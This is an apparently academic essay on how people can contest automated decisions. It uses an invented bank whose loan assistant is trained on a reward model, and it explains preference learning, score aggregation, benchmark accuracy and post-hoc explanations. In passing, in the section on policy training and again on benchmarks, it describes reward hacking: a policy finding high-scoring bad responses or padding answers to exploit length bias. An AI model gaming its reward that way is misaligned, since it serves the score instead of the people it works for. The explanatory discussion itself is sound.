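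A challenge can target the output in a particular case, the reasoning that led to that output, or the whole model. Leofante and colleagues illustrate these targets with a lender whose model consists of three rules. The first rule classifies an applicant who has a job and no career breaks as being in continuous employment. The second grants the loan to applicants in continuous employment, and the third denies it to everyone else.

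#### The output

An applicant can object to the refusal itself without having it explained. Leofante and colleagues observe that she could contest it "no matter the reason", but she does need grounds. The woman in the invented case could send the bank her payslips and her record of repaying earlier loans, and argue that she would repay this one too. Her argument would be the same whether the refusal came from three rules, a classifier or a policy trained on a reward model, so the output is the most promising target when a decision rests on a learned score.

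An explanation would still help her choose her evidence. In one of Leofante and colleagues' examples, an applicant learns that career breaks were the reason for the refusal and responds with proof that the employer encouraged the breaks for training. Without the explanation, the applicant would have had no reason to mention training.

#### The reasoning in one case

If the woman had applied to the lender with three rules, she could have objected to two specific steps: that a break for parental leave means she was not continuously employed, and that this is enough to refuse her. An explanation is essential for this target, but not every kind is enough. A feature-attribution explanation, which estimates how much each item in a file contributed to the output, might show that the break counted against her. The rules are more useful because they show that the lender treats parental leave like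 any other break. Leofante and colleagues also want explanations to be faithful, so that the dispute concerns the system's real reasoning, and robust, so that two people with similar files don't receive drastically different explanations.

The bank's caseworker has no such rules to show her. The reward model that shaped the caseworker in training is also a separate model, so even a perfect account of how the caseworker processed her file might not reveal why its training had favoured refusals like hers. Leofante and colleagues assume a single decision model for simplicity, but allow that a system may contain several.

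#### The whole model

A regulator who reads the three rules can see that they make no exception for career breaks, and can object without having a particular applicant in mind. A similar objection to the bank is that nobody should decide who gets credit with a system trained on loan officers' unexplained preferences. An individual applicant would struggle to make that case because she would first have to find out how the bank trained the system. Some submissions in Lyons and colleagues' study noted the same difficulty with contesting a system's design, and a number of them favoured class actions or letting other bodies bring a challenge on someone's behalf.

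#### What the model leaves out

Leofante and colleagues set aside challenges to the input, which they call trivial because correcting a file doesn't require changing the model. The omission is reasonable from an engineer's point of view but odd for the people being decided about, because a false entry is about the most ordinary ground for an appeal. The woman whose benefits office recorded a second job she never had was contesting only that entry. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) does include the input, along with the algorithm and the output, among the things an appeal can challenge.

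Redress also depends on the kind of model. In the three-rule example, Leofante and colleagues would rewrite the first rule to allow for breaks for training or parental leave. A model learned from data may require fine-tuning or retraining. A bank could instead grant this one loan and leave the model unchanged, which would satisfy the woman but wouldn't help the next applicant returning from parental leave.

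The whole scheme is a proposal. Leofante and colleagues say a complete contestable system would still take considerable engineering. They recommend building one with computational argumentation, in which software weighs explicit arguments for and against a conclusion.

### A standard outside the system

None of the five parts provides a standard for deciding whether the applicant or the bank is right. Henin and Le Métayer, whose work much of this literature draws on, address this problem by distinguishing between explaining a decision and justifying it by norms from outside the system. Alfrink and colleagues follow them in arguing that decision subjects should receive a justification as well as an explanation, because of a danger called the "self-production of norms". The worry appears to be that a system's outputs become the standard for judging whether those outputs are right.

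Reward models are especially prone to circular justification. If the woman asks why refusing her was better than approving her, the bank can reply that refusal scored higher. If she then asks why a higher score makes it better, the bank can reply that the score measures which response is better. To challenge this reasoning, she needs a standard that is independent of the reward model.

Dignum and colleagues show how an outside standard changes a dispute. A lender explains a refusal by saying that it considered the applicant's age. This may be true, but it does not justify the refusal under anti-discrimination law. If the lender has a policy that a loan must end before the borrower retires, it can cite that policy, and the applicant can then argue that the lender has her retirement date wrong or that the policy is unlawful.

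*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) notes that a justification does not have to describe the process that produced the decision. Someone could therefore justify a refusal without knowing how the software arrived at it. Muralidharan and Savulescu consider this an advantage. They argue that an algorithm that lets people understand why its decision is correct supports contestability better than one whose inner workings are open to inspection. The risk is that a bank could let the model decide and then look for a respectable reason. If parental leave had caused the refusal, a justification that cited the size of the loan would hide what the woman needed to know.

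Henin and Le Métayer turned their approach into a tool, Algocate, which generates evidence for and against a decision by reference to norms. Freiesleben and colleagues think the idea is sound but hard to put into practice, because someone first has to write out the decision norms completely in logical form and rank the possible arguments by strength. A bank that trained its caseworker on choices alone has not written out its norms or ranked the arguments.

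### Two ways for a decision to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues avoid the need for a full set of written norms by holding the decision-maker to its own aim. Suppose a lender wants to lend only to people who will repay. In slightly simplified notation, let y be 1 if a particular applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. The lender cannot observe y when it decides, so it relies on features such as income and employment. Let x be her true features, and p(x) the true probability that someone with those features would repay. The lender also chooses a threshold, τ, for how likely repayment must be. This gives three decisions to compare, where 1 means lend and 0 means refuse:

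- The decision that fits the fact is y.
- The decision that her features warrant, d(x), is 1 if p(x) > τ, and otherwise 0.
- The actual decision, a(x′), is 1 if q(x′) > τ, and otherwise 0. Here x′ is what the lender's file says about her, and q is the model's estimate of the probability.

A decision is *normatively contestable* if it is wrong about the fact at issue (a(x′) ≠ y). It is *epistemically contestable* if it differs from what the person's features warrant (a(x′) ≠ d(x)). An epistemic error can occur because the person's file is wrong (x′ differs from x), because the model estimates badly (q differs from p), or both.

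A refusal can be epistemically contestable without being normatively contestable, or the reverse, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a lender requires an estimated repayment chance of 0.80. One applicant's true features give her a 0.86 chance of repaying, but the model overweights a gap in her work record and estimates 0.74, so the lender refuses her. The refusal is epistemically contestable whether or not she would have repaid, and it is also normatively contestable if she would have. Another applicant has a true chance of 0.60, which the model estimates exactly, so the lender refuses him too. He then wins the lottery and could have repaid easily. His refusal is normatively contestable because it misjudged whether he would repay, but it is not epistemically contestable because his features warranted it, and he could hardly have proved at the time that he would repay.

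The word "normative" may mislead here, because the norm is the lender's own and need not be fair. These definitions do not cover the complaint of an applicant who thinks the threshold is too strict or the lender's aim is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can contest decisions on such ethical grounds, but they leave those grounds aside. They start from the decision-maker's principles because most disputes never reach a court, and in a negotiation it is awkward for a bank to reject an argument that follows from its own stated aim. They also argue that the usual explanations of a model's output cannot establish either kind of error, but that other evidence sometimes can.

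Applying these definitions to the bank's caseworker requires knowing the bank's aim, which the bank itself may never have considered. If the aim is to lend to people who will repay, y has its usual meaning. The caseworker may never have estimated a probability, but its refusal can still differ from y or from d(x), and the woman can argue that it does. If the aim is instead to decide as the bank's loan officers would, y is 1 if they would have approved her, and her repayment record matters only to the extent that it would have swayed them. She could test whether they would have approved her by having several officers read her file. She would therefore do well to make the bank say which aim it has before she argues about evidence.

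### Five conditions for an appeal

These accounts overlap enough to yield a working test, although none of them sets it out in this form. An appeal against an automated decision can be expected to work if:

1. the organisation gives a reason specific to the case;
2. the reason is faithful, so that it reports what in fact determined the decision;
3. there is a standard outside the system by which the decision can be wrong;
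4. a reviewer is able to weigh new evidence;
5. the result changes when the challenge succeeds.

Tajouri and colleagues describe a lender that refused a man a loan on the ground that his debts exceeded 45 percent of his income. If that limit really decided the case, the lender meets the first three conditions, because the reason is about him and the credit policy, with the national rules behind it, supplies the standard. Whether it meets the other two depends on how it can respond to his new permanent job. If nobody at the lender has the power to consider the job, or if someone considers it, agrees with him and still can't release the money, a clear and honest reason does him little good.

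The reviewer needs more than the authority and competence that European guidance already requires. Alfrink and colleagues warn that a person who sees only what the system supplied may not be much of a safeguard. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces early drafts, handwritten notes or a version history. A professor can consider this evidence, but a detector that looked only at the finished essay could not. Sarra (2020) argues in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* that the GDPR's right to contest cannot be reduced to a right to human intervention or to a general opposition to the outcome. Alfrink and colleagues read Sarra as saying that the two sides must be able to exchange arguments about the particular case.

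### Whether an appeal needs a reason at all

Some would dispute that an appeal needs a specific and faithful reason. In a de novo review, a loan officer could read the woman's file and anything she wanted to add, apply the bank's lending criteria and decide afresh, without knowing why the caseworker refused her, or even that it had. Leofante and colleagues' point about challenging the output supports this view, since the applicant can object to the refusal whatever the reason for it. So does the fact that one can justify a decision without explaining how it was made. If such a review is enough, it matters much less that a reward model gives no reasons, because the officer decides without relying on the model.

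Dignum and colleagues describe a scheme in between, in which the organisation makes the first argument. This may be no more than "Your loan should be rejected". The applicant can dispute it without giving a reason, by asserting the opposite. That has the same effect as asking why, and the organisation must then find a better argument or lose. This is a considerable advantage for an applicant who knows nothing about the model, provided that the procedure puts the burden of justifying the decision on the organisation.

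One difficulty with relying on fresh review alone is that an applicant who doesn't know what counted against her has to guess what to send. She might submit three years of bank statements and never mention that she was on parental leave, and the reviewing officer might then see the same unexplained gap. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, hold that contestation requires "transparency of rationale", which this applicant lacks.

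Cost is also an obstacle, because a bank saves much less by automating if every refused applicant can have a full human decision. Some of the Australian submissions doubted that human review could work at scale. National Australia Bank objected that a decision remade by a human can be biased and hard to reproduce.

The invented case also has a problem specific to learned preferences. The bank's reviewers are likely to be the loan officers whose choices trained the reward model, or their close colleagues. If they tend to mark people down for gaps in employment, a fresh decision may repeat the preference that the model learned from them. A written lending standard would give them something to check that habit against, so fresh review seems to depend more on an outside standard than an appeal with reasons does.

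Fresh review is also poorly suited to a complaint about the reason for a decision. A new decision may give the woman the loan, but even then it won't show whether the bank penalised her for taking parental leave, because the reviewer never asked why the caseworker refused her. To show that, she needs a faithful account of the first decision, or figures on how the bank treats other parents.

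## How a reward model is learned and what its score leaves out

In the invented loan case, the bank's developers first fit a reward model to records of the officers' choices, then use its scores to train the caseworker. The records omit some information that a refused applicant might want, and both rounds of training discard more.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. It gives every option a score and predicts people's choices from the gap between two scores. If r(x, y) is the score for response y to application x, the predicted probability that an officer prefers refusing to approving is

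P(refuse preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, refuse) − r(x, approve))).

Suppose the model scores "refuse" at 1.9 and "approve" at 1.2 for the woman's application. The gap is 0.7, and 1/(1 + e^−0.7) is about 0.67, so the model predicts that an officer would prefer refusal about two times in three. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a gap of 3 would give about 0.95.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from an assumption about how people choose. An officer attaches a fixed value to each response, but on any given day a random error shifts each value up or down. She prefers refusal if its value plus its error exceeds the value of approval plus its error. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the difference between two of them follows the logistic distribution.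 The chance that this difference is smaller than t is then 1/(1 + e^−t). Setting t to the value of refusal minus the value of approval gives the formula for the chance that she prefers refusal. Economists call this the binary logit model (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*) and have long used it to study people's choices.

To train the reward model, developers penalise it for each recorded choice by −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the response the officer preferred. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.40 if the officer preferred refusal and 1.10 if she preferred approval. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average penalty. If officers preferred refusal in 67 of every 100 applications that the network treats like the woman's, the average penalty for those applications is smallest when refusal scores about 0.7 higher than approval. The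 probability of 0.67 is therefore an estimate of how often officers would choose refusal.

### Choices without reasons

An officer who prefers refusal leaves the same record whatever her reason. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, lists possible causes of a recorded preference: a deep ethical commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding of the options, or an attempt to influence the system. Spizzirri argues that we cannot distinguish these by collecting more data of the same kind. The paper uses this point in a broader argument about whether fixed specifications can capture human values, but the point holds independently of that argument.

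Suppose three officers each refuse an application with a gap in the work record. One distrusts gaps, another thinks the applicant's debts are too high, and the third misreads a date. The reward model receives three identical labels and may learn from all of them to mark down gaps. If an applicant later asks why gaps count, the bank can't find the answer in the training data, because nobody entered it. The bank could have asked officers to write down a reason with each choice. That would have slowed them down, and their stated reasons might not have been their real ones, but the bank would have had a record to check.

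### Merging people who disagree

The prediction of 0.67 fits two different banks. In one, two-thirds of the officers would always refuse the woman and a third would always approve her. In the other, every officer is unsure and would refuse her on two days out of three. If she knew she was dealing with the first bank, she could argue that a third of its officers would have lent to her. But the score is the same in both cases, so she could find out only if the bank had kept a record of who made each choice.

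Averaging can also hide strong disagreement completely. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment with two reward functions, each the exact negative of the other. Their average is zero everywhere, so standard training has nothing to learn from. If half the bank's officers strongly favoured refusing people with gaps and half favoured approving them just as strongly, the two responses would get equal scores, as they would if no officer had a preference.

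With three or more options, merging can reverse a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) builds on a proof that standard preference training ranks options in the same order as a Borda count, a voting method that gives points for each place in a voter's ranking. The paper's example has five people choosing among colours, but the same rankings could arise with loans. If three of five officers would approve an application and two would refuse it, approval scores higher when those are the only options. Suppose the bank then adds a harsher option, refusing the applicant and barring her from reapplying for a year. The three lenient officers rank the options approve, refuse, bar, and the two strict ones rank them refuse, bar, approve. With two points for first place and one for second, refusal gets 7 points, approval 6 and barring 2. Refusal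 now scores highest, although no officer has changed her mind about whether to lend and none ranked the new option first.

This result depends on how the bank collects its data. Dong and colleagues mention a more reassuring proof, by Xiao and others, that standard training does follow majority preferences if a single evaluator labels each comparison. An applicant would have to know how the bank divided the labeling among evaluators to know which result applied to her.

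A reward model can rank two options wrongly even when all its labellers agree on which is better. Rawat simulated a case constructed by Ge and colleagues, in which every labeller prefers one option to another that is nearly identical. With 2,000 comparisons per pair, the fitted reward ranked those two options the wrong way round in all 30 runs, and the error had become more common as more data was collected. The case is contrived, and the reward was a simple weighted sum of two features, so the simulation doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

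### The trade-off between detail and consistency

A more detailed model might seem to be the remedy for all this. Dong and colleagues show that extra detail has a cost. A reward model usually has two parts: an encoder, which turns a response into a list of numbers, and a small scoring head, which turns that list into a score. If the encoder gives two responses the same numbers, they must get the same score. Dong and colleagues compare the model's average penalty with the lowest penalty that any predictor could achieve, and prove that the excess splits exactly into two parts:

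excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

The embedding loss comes from the encoder treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no set of scores can reproduce, however much detail the encoder keeps.

The bank's caseworker has only two possible responses to each application, and the gap between two scores can match any split of opinion. When an employer ranks candidates for a vacancy, each candidate is an option, and with three or more the scores may be unable to match the splits. Suppose three managers compare candidates A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second C, A, B, and the third B, C, A. Each manager is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To predict a two-thirds preference, a reward model needs a gap of ln 2, about 0.69. The gaps of A over B, B over C and C over A would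 then have to add up to 2.08, but for any three fixed scores they add up to zero. The model fits best when it gives all three candidates the same score, which predicts an even split on every pair, although the managers split two to one on each.

Suppose A has worked abroad, B has changed careers and C has done both. If the encoder records only work abroad, it can't distinguish A from C. This hides the managers' preference for C over A, and the error counts as embedding loss. If the encoder also records career changes, it distinguishes all three candidates, so the cycle becomes visible and the error counts as agreement cost instead.

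The general theorem sets a minimum for the excess loss. As the encoder becomes more detailed, the part of this minimum that measures lost information never rises, provided that each new version keeps every distinction the previous one made. Under the same condition, the part that depends on how many cycles the encoder reveals never falls, although the actual agreement cost need not rise at every step. Dong and colleagues ran experiments with simulated preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot answers. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. They also show that training the encoder and the scoring head together, as developers usually do, is not guaranteed to find that point.

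This makes a rejected candidate's argument that the model should have considered more about her weaker than it sounds. A fuller encoder might capture something important, such as the reason for a career break. But it might also show that the managers have no consistent ranking of the candidates, in which case their preferences never determined her exact position.

### Several rewards for the same choices

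Adding the same constant to both of the woman's scores doesn't change the gap between them, so scores of 101.9 and 101.2 give the same prediction and training penalty as 1.9 and 1.2. The constant can also differ from one application to the next. Rawat demonstrates this with a small model of when to replace a bus-style engine, computing the policy that known rewards produce and then recovering rewards from that policy. The recovered differences between actions were exactly right, but the scores themselves were 0.76 too low at low mileage and 0.10 too high at high mileage.

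So if refusing one applicant scores 1.9 and refusing another scores 1.4, the officers' choices alone don't establish that the bank has a stronger case against the first. If the bank refused everyone whose "refuse" score exceeded some threshold, it would be relying on numbers that its data don't determine.

Rewards can also differ in ways that matter more than a constant. Rawat notes that comparisons identify reward differences only for the kinds of options people compared. Suppose that nearly all past applicants with gaps in their work records also had short careers. A reward model that marks down gaps and one that marks down short careers would then fit the officers' choices about equally well. They would score a woman with a long career and one gap differently, and the data would not show which score was right. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when equally good models give different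 answers for the same person.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) found disagreement of this kind in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. They trained ten scoring heads on the same roughly 50,000 preference pairs with the same settings. On each of four sets of test questions, the variance of the ten scores for a single answer averaged more than 4, or a typical spread of about 2 points. That could have happened if each head had simply added a different constant to all its scores, but the gaps between preferred and rejected answers also varied substantially. Heads with different gaps can still choose the same answer, since gaps of 2 and 5 both favour it. But the ten heads shared one frozen language model, so ten complete retrainings might well have disagreed more. For an application as close as the woman's, with a gap of only 0.7, a modest change could turn a refusal into an approval.

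Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and part of its score may come from that model rather than from the labellers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten leading reward models scored different words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement, such as "success", more than models built on Google's Gemma, which favoured words about relationships, such as "love". Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both base models, with identical data and settings. After 77,000 preference pairs, the difference had shrunk but not disappeared. In another series of runs, about 100,000 pairs greatly reduced it, but models built on a third base, Qwen, still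 differed from the others.

One-word answers are very different from loan files, and nobody has shown that a base model's values affect lending. But the bank has only several thousand choices, far fewer than these experiments used, so it could not safely tell the woman that her score reflects only its officers' preferences.

### From scores to a policy

In the second round of training, the caseworker earns reward for its responses and pays a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is unreliable on responses unlike those it was trained on, and a policy trained without it tends to find responses that score well and are bad, which researchers call reward hacking. If π₀ is the starting model, r the reward and λ the weight of the penalty, the policy that best balances the two is

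π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ).

In words, training multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows with its score, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to refuse or approve the woman, and λ is 0.5. The odds of refusal become e^(0.7/0.5), or about 4.1 to 1, so the trained caseworker refuses her about 80 percent of the time. Other settings give very different results from the same two scores:

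| Starting chance of refusal | Penalty weight | Trained chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 67% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 80% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 50% |

The officers' choices are the same in every row, but an engineer who lowers the penalty weight can turn a preference that a third of officers might not share into near-certain refusal. If the bank also sets the caseworker to always give its most probable answer, as it might for consistency, an 80 percent chance of refusal becomes a certainty.

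There is some evidence that real training exaggerates majorities in this way. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports on three language models trained by five methods on data that mixed the views of political parties in eleven proportions. When the mix was unbalanced, the trained models tended to exaggerate the imbalance. This pattern held across random seeds, although the same model trained on the same data could still give different answers depending on the seed.

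The formula describes ideal training, and a real policy only approximates it. Errors in the reward can also make the policy worse by the standard the reward was meant to capture. In a toy example with three options, Banerjee and colleagues added random error to the true rewards and trained a policy on the result. The policy had a 39 percent chance of doing worse than choosing at random. When training accounted for how uncertain each score was, the chance fell to 0.15 percent.

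#### Training without a reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the recorded choices. It raises the probability of preferred responses relative to the starting model and lowers that of rejected ones. Rawat shows how this follows from the formula above, which gives the best policy for a reward and can be rearranged to recover the reward from that policy, up to a constant. For a caseworker that went from 50 to 80 percent refusal with λ at 0.5, the implied reward gap between refusing and not refusing is 0.5 × ln(0.80/0.20), or about 0.7.

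A bank that used DPO would have no reward model to show anyone, though it could reconstruct the implied reward gap if it had kept the starting model. The merging problems remain, and Dong and colleagues extend their trade-off to DPO. Implied rewards may also be less accurate than explicit ones. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) compared two models from the same family. The one with an explicit reward picked the right response in 62.7 percent of pairs, compared with 55.4 percent for the DPO version.

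Other methods learn which of two responses people prefer instead of giving each response a single score. Maura-Rivero and colleagues favour this approach because it can respect majorities and handle preferences that form a cycle. When no option beats all the others, the policy picks among several at random. That is reasonable for a chatbot asked to name the best colour, but a rejected job applicant might not accept being turned down by chance.

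### How often reward models are wrong

Developers measure reward models with benchmarks, which are sets of comparisons in which someone has already picked the better answer. Scores vary widely between benchmarks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that the best models choose correctly about 93 percent of the time on the original RewardBench. One of them, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 93.1 percent. Version 0.2 of that model scored 64.7 percent on RM-Bench, in a comparison reproduced in *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

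*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes RM-Bench as a test of whether a reward model can detect small differences in content without being influenced by style. Another Skywork model, built on Gemma, got 88.9 percent of the easy comparisons right but only 42.1 percent of the hard ones. Guessing would get half of them right, so something other than content was probably biasing the model towards the wrong answer. Length is a commonly suspected cause. If labellers tend to choose fuller answers, a reward model can learn to reward length itself, and a policy trained on it will pad its answers. An employer who used such a model to score cover letters might favour the applicants who wrote most.

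Newer models get most of this test right. In a 2026 comparison, a Skywork model trained on 40 million preference pairs scored 96.0 percent on RM-Bench overall and 93.5 percent on the hard comparisons. But a model that does well on one benchmark can score much lower on another. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 92.8 percent on RM-Bench with its original training data, scored 68.0 percent on RMGAP.

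Zhou and Li designed RMGAP to test whether reward models can adapt to what a particular user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, they generated four responses in different styles, such as a terse legal definition and a chatty explanation for teenagers. They wrote requests that each made one of the four the right choice, and phrased each request in three ways. The best score among 24 reward models was 70.0 percent when choosing between two responses and 49.3 percent when choosing among four, where guessing would give 25 percent. Language models wrote both the requests and the responses, so results with real users might differ.

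A model's accuracy is also a poor guide to which people it gets wrong. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) warns of this in its title, and *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) found that reward models often struggle to capture several dimensions of preference at once. This weakness could matter to a lender, whose officers consider income, debts and stability together.

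None of these benchmarks contains a loan file or a job application. The closest evidence about decisions about people comes from Indeed's candidate scorer, which was weakest on close cases. Appeals are likely to include many such cases, where high average accuracy is least informative.

### What a score does well

A reward model has advantages over the officers it learned from. It normally gives the same file the same score each time, whereas an officer may decide differently on a different day. It also never ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. Forcing every preference onto one scale can also reduce error, because each comparison then helps to estimate many others. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) gives an example in which the true preferences do fit a single scale. In that example, a model that learned each pair separately had less data for each estimate, which could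 leave larger errors for a policy to exploit.

Small changes in wording can make a reward model's rankings inconsistent. In Zhou and Li's tests, the most accurate dedicated reward model ranked four responses the same way under all three phrasings only 58 percent of the time. A much larger general-purpose language model, asked to write out a ranking, did so 16 percent of the time.

Anyone with access to a reward model can also test it on as many inputs as they like. Christian and colleagues scored every word in the models' vocabularies as an answer to each of their questions. The bank could score thousands of applications with and without a gap in employment. A loan officer asked to judge thousands of near-identical files would soon notice what the bank was testing, and would tire long before finishing. Methods for interpreting reward models build on this access, though the woman would not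 normally have it.

Defenders can fairly add that human judgement is often tacit too, so it would be odd to reject a reward model on that ground. An experienced loan officer may feel uneasy about an application without being able to say why, and the reason she eventually gives may be one she thought of afterwards. But a reviewer can ask the officer what troubled her, whereas asking the reward model again produces another score. If the officer mentions the eleven-month gap, even as an afterthought, the bank has committed itself to a claim that the applicant can dispute by explaining her parental leave.

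### What the score offers an appeal

A working appeal needs a reason specific to the case. The woman's scores are specific to her application, and the bank could put them into words: "We estimate that two in three of our officers would prefer to refuse you." But this doesn't mention anything in her file, so she can't tell whether to send her payslips or proof of her leave.

The reason given must also be faithful to what determined the decision. When an organisation ranks people directly by their scores, reporting the score is faithful, though it helps them very little. The bank's caseworker, however, does not use the reward model when it decides. With the same scores, its chance of refusing her could be 50 or 99.9 percent, depending on its starting model and the penalty weight, so telling her only about the reward would leave out part of the cause. To tell her that the gap in her work record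 was decisive, the bank would need evidence from some other method, because neither the officers' labels nor the two scores contain that reason.

A reward model predicts people's judgments, so their actual judgments can serve as the outside standard an appeal needs. If most officers who read a loan applicant's file without seeing the score preferred to approve the loan, she would have a ground for appeal even if nobody could explain the score. That ground works only against the model's errors. If the officers also marked her down for parental leave, the model would have predicted their judgment correctly, and she would need another standard, such as discrimination law.

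## Explaining a score after the fact

The bank has no record of why its caseworker refused the woman, but it can change details in her file and see whether the caseworker's answer changes. Many post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the output, start from experiments like this. These experiments only require running the model, so they work on classifiers, reward models and trained policies.

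### Four explanations of one refusal

Suppose the caseworker gives the woman a 20 percent chance of approval. The bank has set it to give the more probable answer, so it refuses anyone below 50 percent. Four well-known methods would each give her different information about that refusal.

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar file that would have received the other decision. To find one for a refused loan applicant, a program changes one or more values in her file, runs the model on each altered version, and returns the approved version closest to the original. Somebody has to define "closest", since there is no natural way to compare a month of employment with a hundred euros of income. The bank might tell her that it would have approved her loan without the eleven-month gap in her employment, or that it would have approved a smaller loan. Both statements can be true, and the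 bank chooses which one she sees, but the first helps her contest the refusal while the second only helps her apply again.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to a complicated one near a single case. The program makes many slightly altered copies of the woman's file, records the caseworker's chance of approval for each, and fits a weighted sum of the features to the results. She receives the weights. A weight of −0.04 for each month of the gap would mean that, for files like hers, an extra month lowers the chance of approval by about four percentage points. The sum only approximates the caseworker's results, and the average squared difference between the two measures the error.

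Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, divide a result among the features that produced it. The calculation starts from the model's average output and reveals the woman's features one at a time, measuring how far each one moves the output. Because the order affects the answer, the method averages over every possible order. Suppose the average chance of approval is 60 percent, and only her gap and the size of her loan matter. Revealing the gap alone lowers the chance to 40 percent, revealing the loan size alone lowers it to 50, and revealing both lowers it to 20. The gap therefore lowers the chance by 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, or 25 on average. The loan size lowers it by 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, or 15 on average. The two averages add up to the full 40-point drop.

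She would learn from this that the gap counted for more than the loan size, but not whether the bank would have approved her without the gap. The 50 percent for loan size alone is an average over applicants with and without gaps, not the result for her own file with the gap removed.

An anchor is a rule that almost guarantees the decision for similar files. To find one for an applicant, the program tries conditions that her file meets, such as less than two years in the current job and a gap longer than six months, and samples similar files that also meet them. If the model refuses 97 percent of those files, the rule has a precision of 0.97. The applicant would learn that these two facts are almost enough for a refusal whatever else a file like hers contains, so a slightly higher income probably wouldn't change the model's answer.

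Freiesleben and colleagues show how strange such explanations can look. They trained a decision tree on a public dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants and let it grow without limits. The tree rejected an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344, but the closest counterfactual, a request for 1,382, would have been approved. For the same applicant, LIME gave the loan amount a positive weight, which also implied that asking for more money would improve the chance of approval.

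### What a clash with common sense proves

The applicant could reasonably object that a larger request should not help. Legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas have argued that explanations support such challenges by letting people compare a model's behaviour with their own intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues prove three theorems about how much can be concluded when the two conflict, even if the intuition is correct.

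The theorems use two weaker kinds of error than the ones defined earlier. As before, d(x) is the decision that an applicant's features warrant, a(x) is the actual decision, p(x) is the true probability of repayment and q(x) is the model's estimate. The applicant's neighbourhood contains every possible file within some small distance ε of hers. A decision is *somewhere contestable* if a(z) ≠ d(z) for at least one file z in the neighbourhood. A model is *somewhere inaccurate* if q(z) ≠ p(z) for at least one such file. Inaccuracy is the weaker condition, because a wrong estimate can still fall on the right side of the lender's threshold.

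The first theorem concerns continuity, the intuition that nearly identical applicants should get the same decision. A counterfactual explanation supplies a nearly identical file that the model decides differently. If the two files are less than ε apart and the right decision is the same for both, then one of the model's decisions is contestable, because the model approves one file and refuses the other. It must be wrong about one of them, though it could be either. The intuition also has exceptions, since a lender can rightly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an 18-year-old with the same finances.

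The second theorem concerns monotonicity, the intuition that a change for the better should not count against anyone. Suppose a higher income never lowers the true probability of repayment, yet LIME gives income a negative weight, w. If the model were accurate throughout the neighbourhood, its estimates would never fall as income rose, so LIME's falling line would fit them badly, with an average squared error of at least the variance of w × income across the sampled files. If the error is smaller than that, the model must be inaccurate somewhere in the neighbourhood. The proof assumes that the sampled features vary independently and that the samples stay inside the neighbourhood. The theorem applies only to estimates, not to decisions. The intuition can also fail, for example if some very high incomes come from volatile self-employment.

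The third theorem concerns facts that should be enough to settle a case. Suppose that under a sound lending rule, anyone with large savings should get a loan, while an anchor shows that the model refuses 97 percent of nearby applicants with long gaps. The model then approves applicants with long gaps in at most 3 percent of all nearby files. If 5 percent of nearby files combine large savings with a long gap, the model must refuse some people whom the rule would approve, so its decisions are contestable in at least some cases. Freiesleben and colleagues found such a clash in the German data. A simpler tree refused all 83 training applicants who met one anchor, and 10 of them also met a plausible rule for approval based on savings.

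#### A counterexample

All this can happen to someone who was correctly refused, as in the following example of an invented lender. The numbers are slightly adapted from Freiesleben and colleagues' first counterexample. Each applicant is described by a single number x between 0 and 1, which equals the true probability that they will repay. The lender wants to approve everyone above 0.5. Its model estimates the probability as 2x for applicants below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x for the rest, so it approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. The neighbourhood extends 0.1 in each direction.

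| | Applicant | Counterfactual neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Model's estimate | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Right decision | Refuse | Refuse |
| Model's decision | Refuse | Approve |

The applicant can truthfully complain that the model approves someone almost identical to her. The two are only 0.06 apart and the lender should treat them alike, so the first theorem applies and there is an error nearby. But the error is the other person's approval, and correcting it would still leave the applicant without a loan.

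For an applicant at 0.60, LIME would find a line that fits the same model perfectly but slopes the wrong way, even though the model correctly approves everyone in the neighbourhood.

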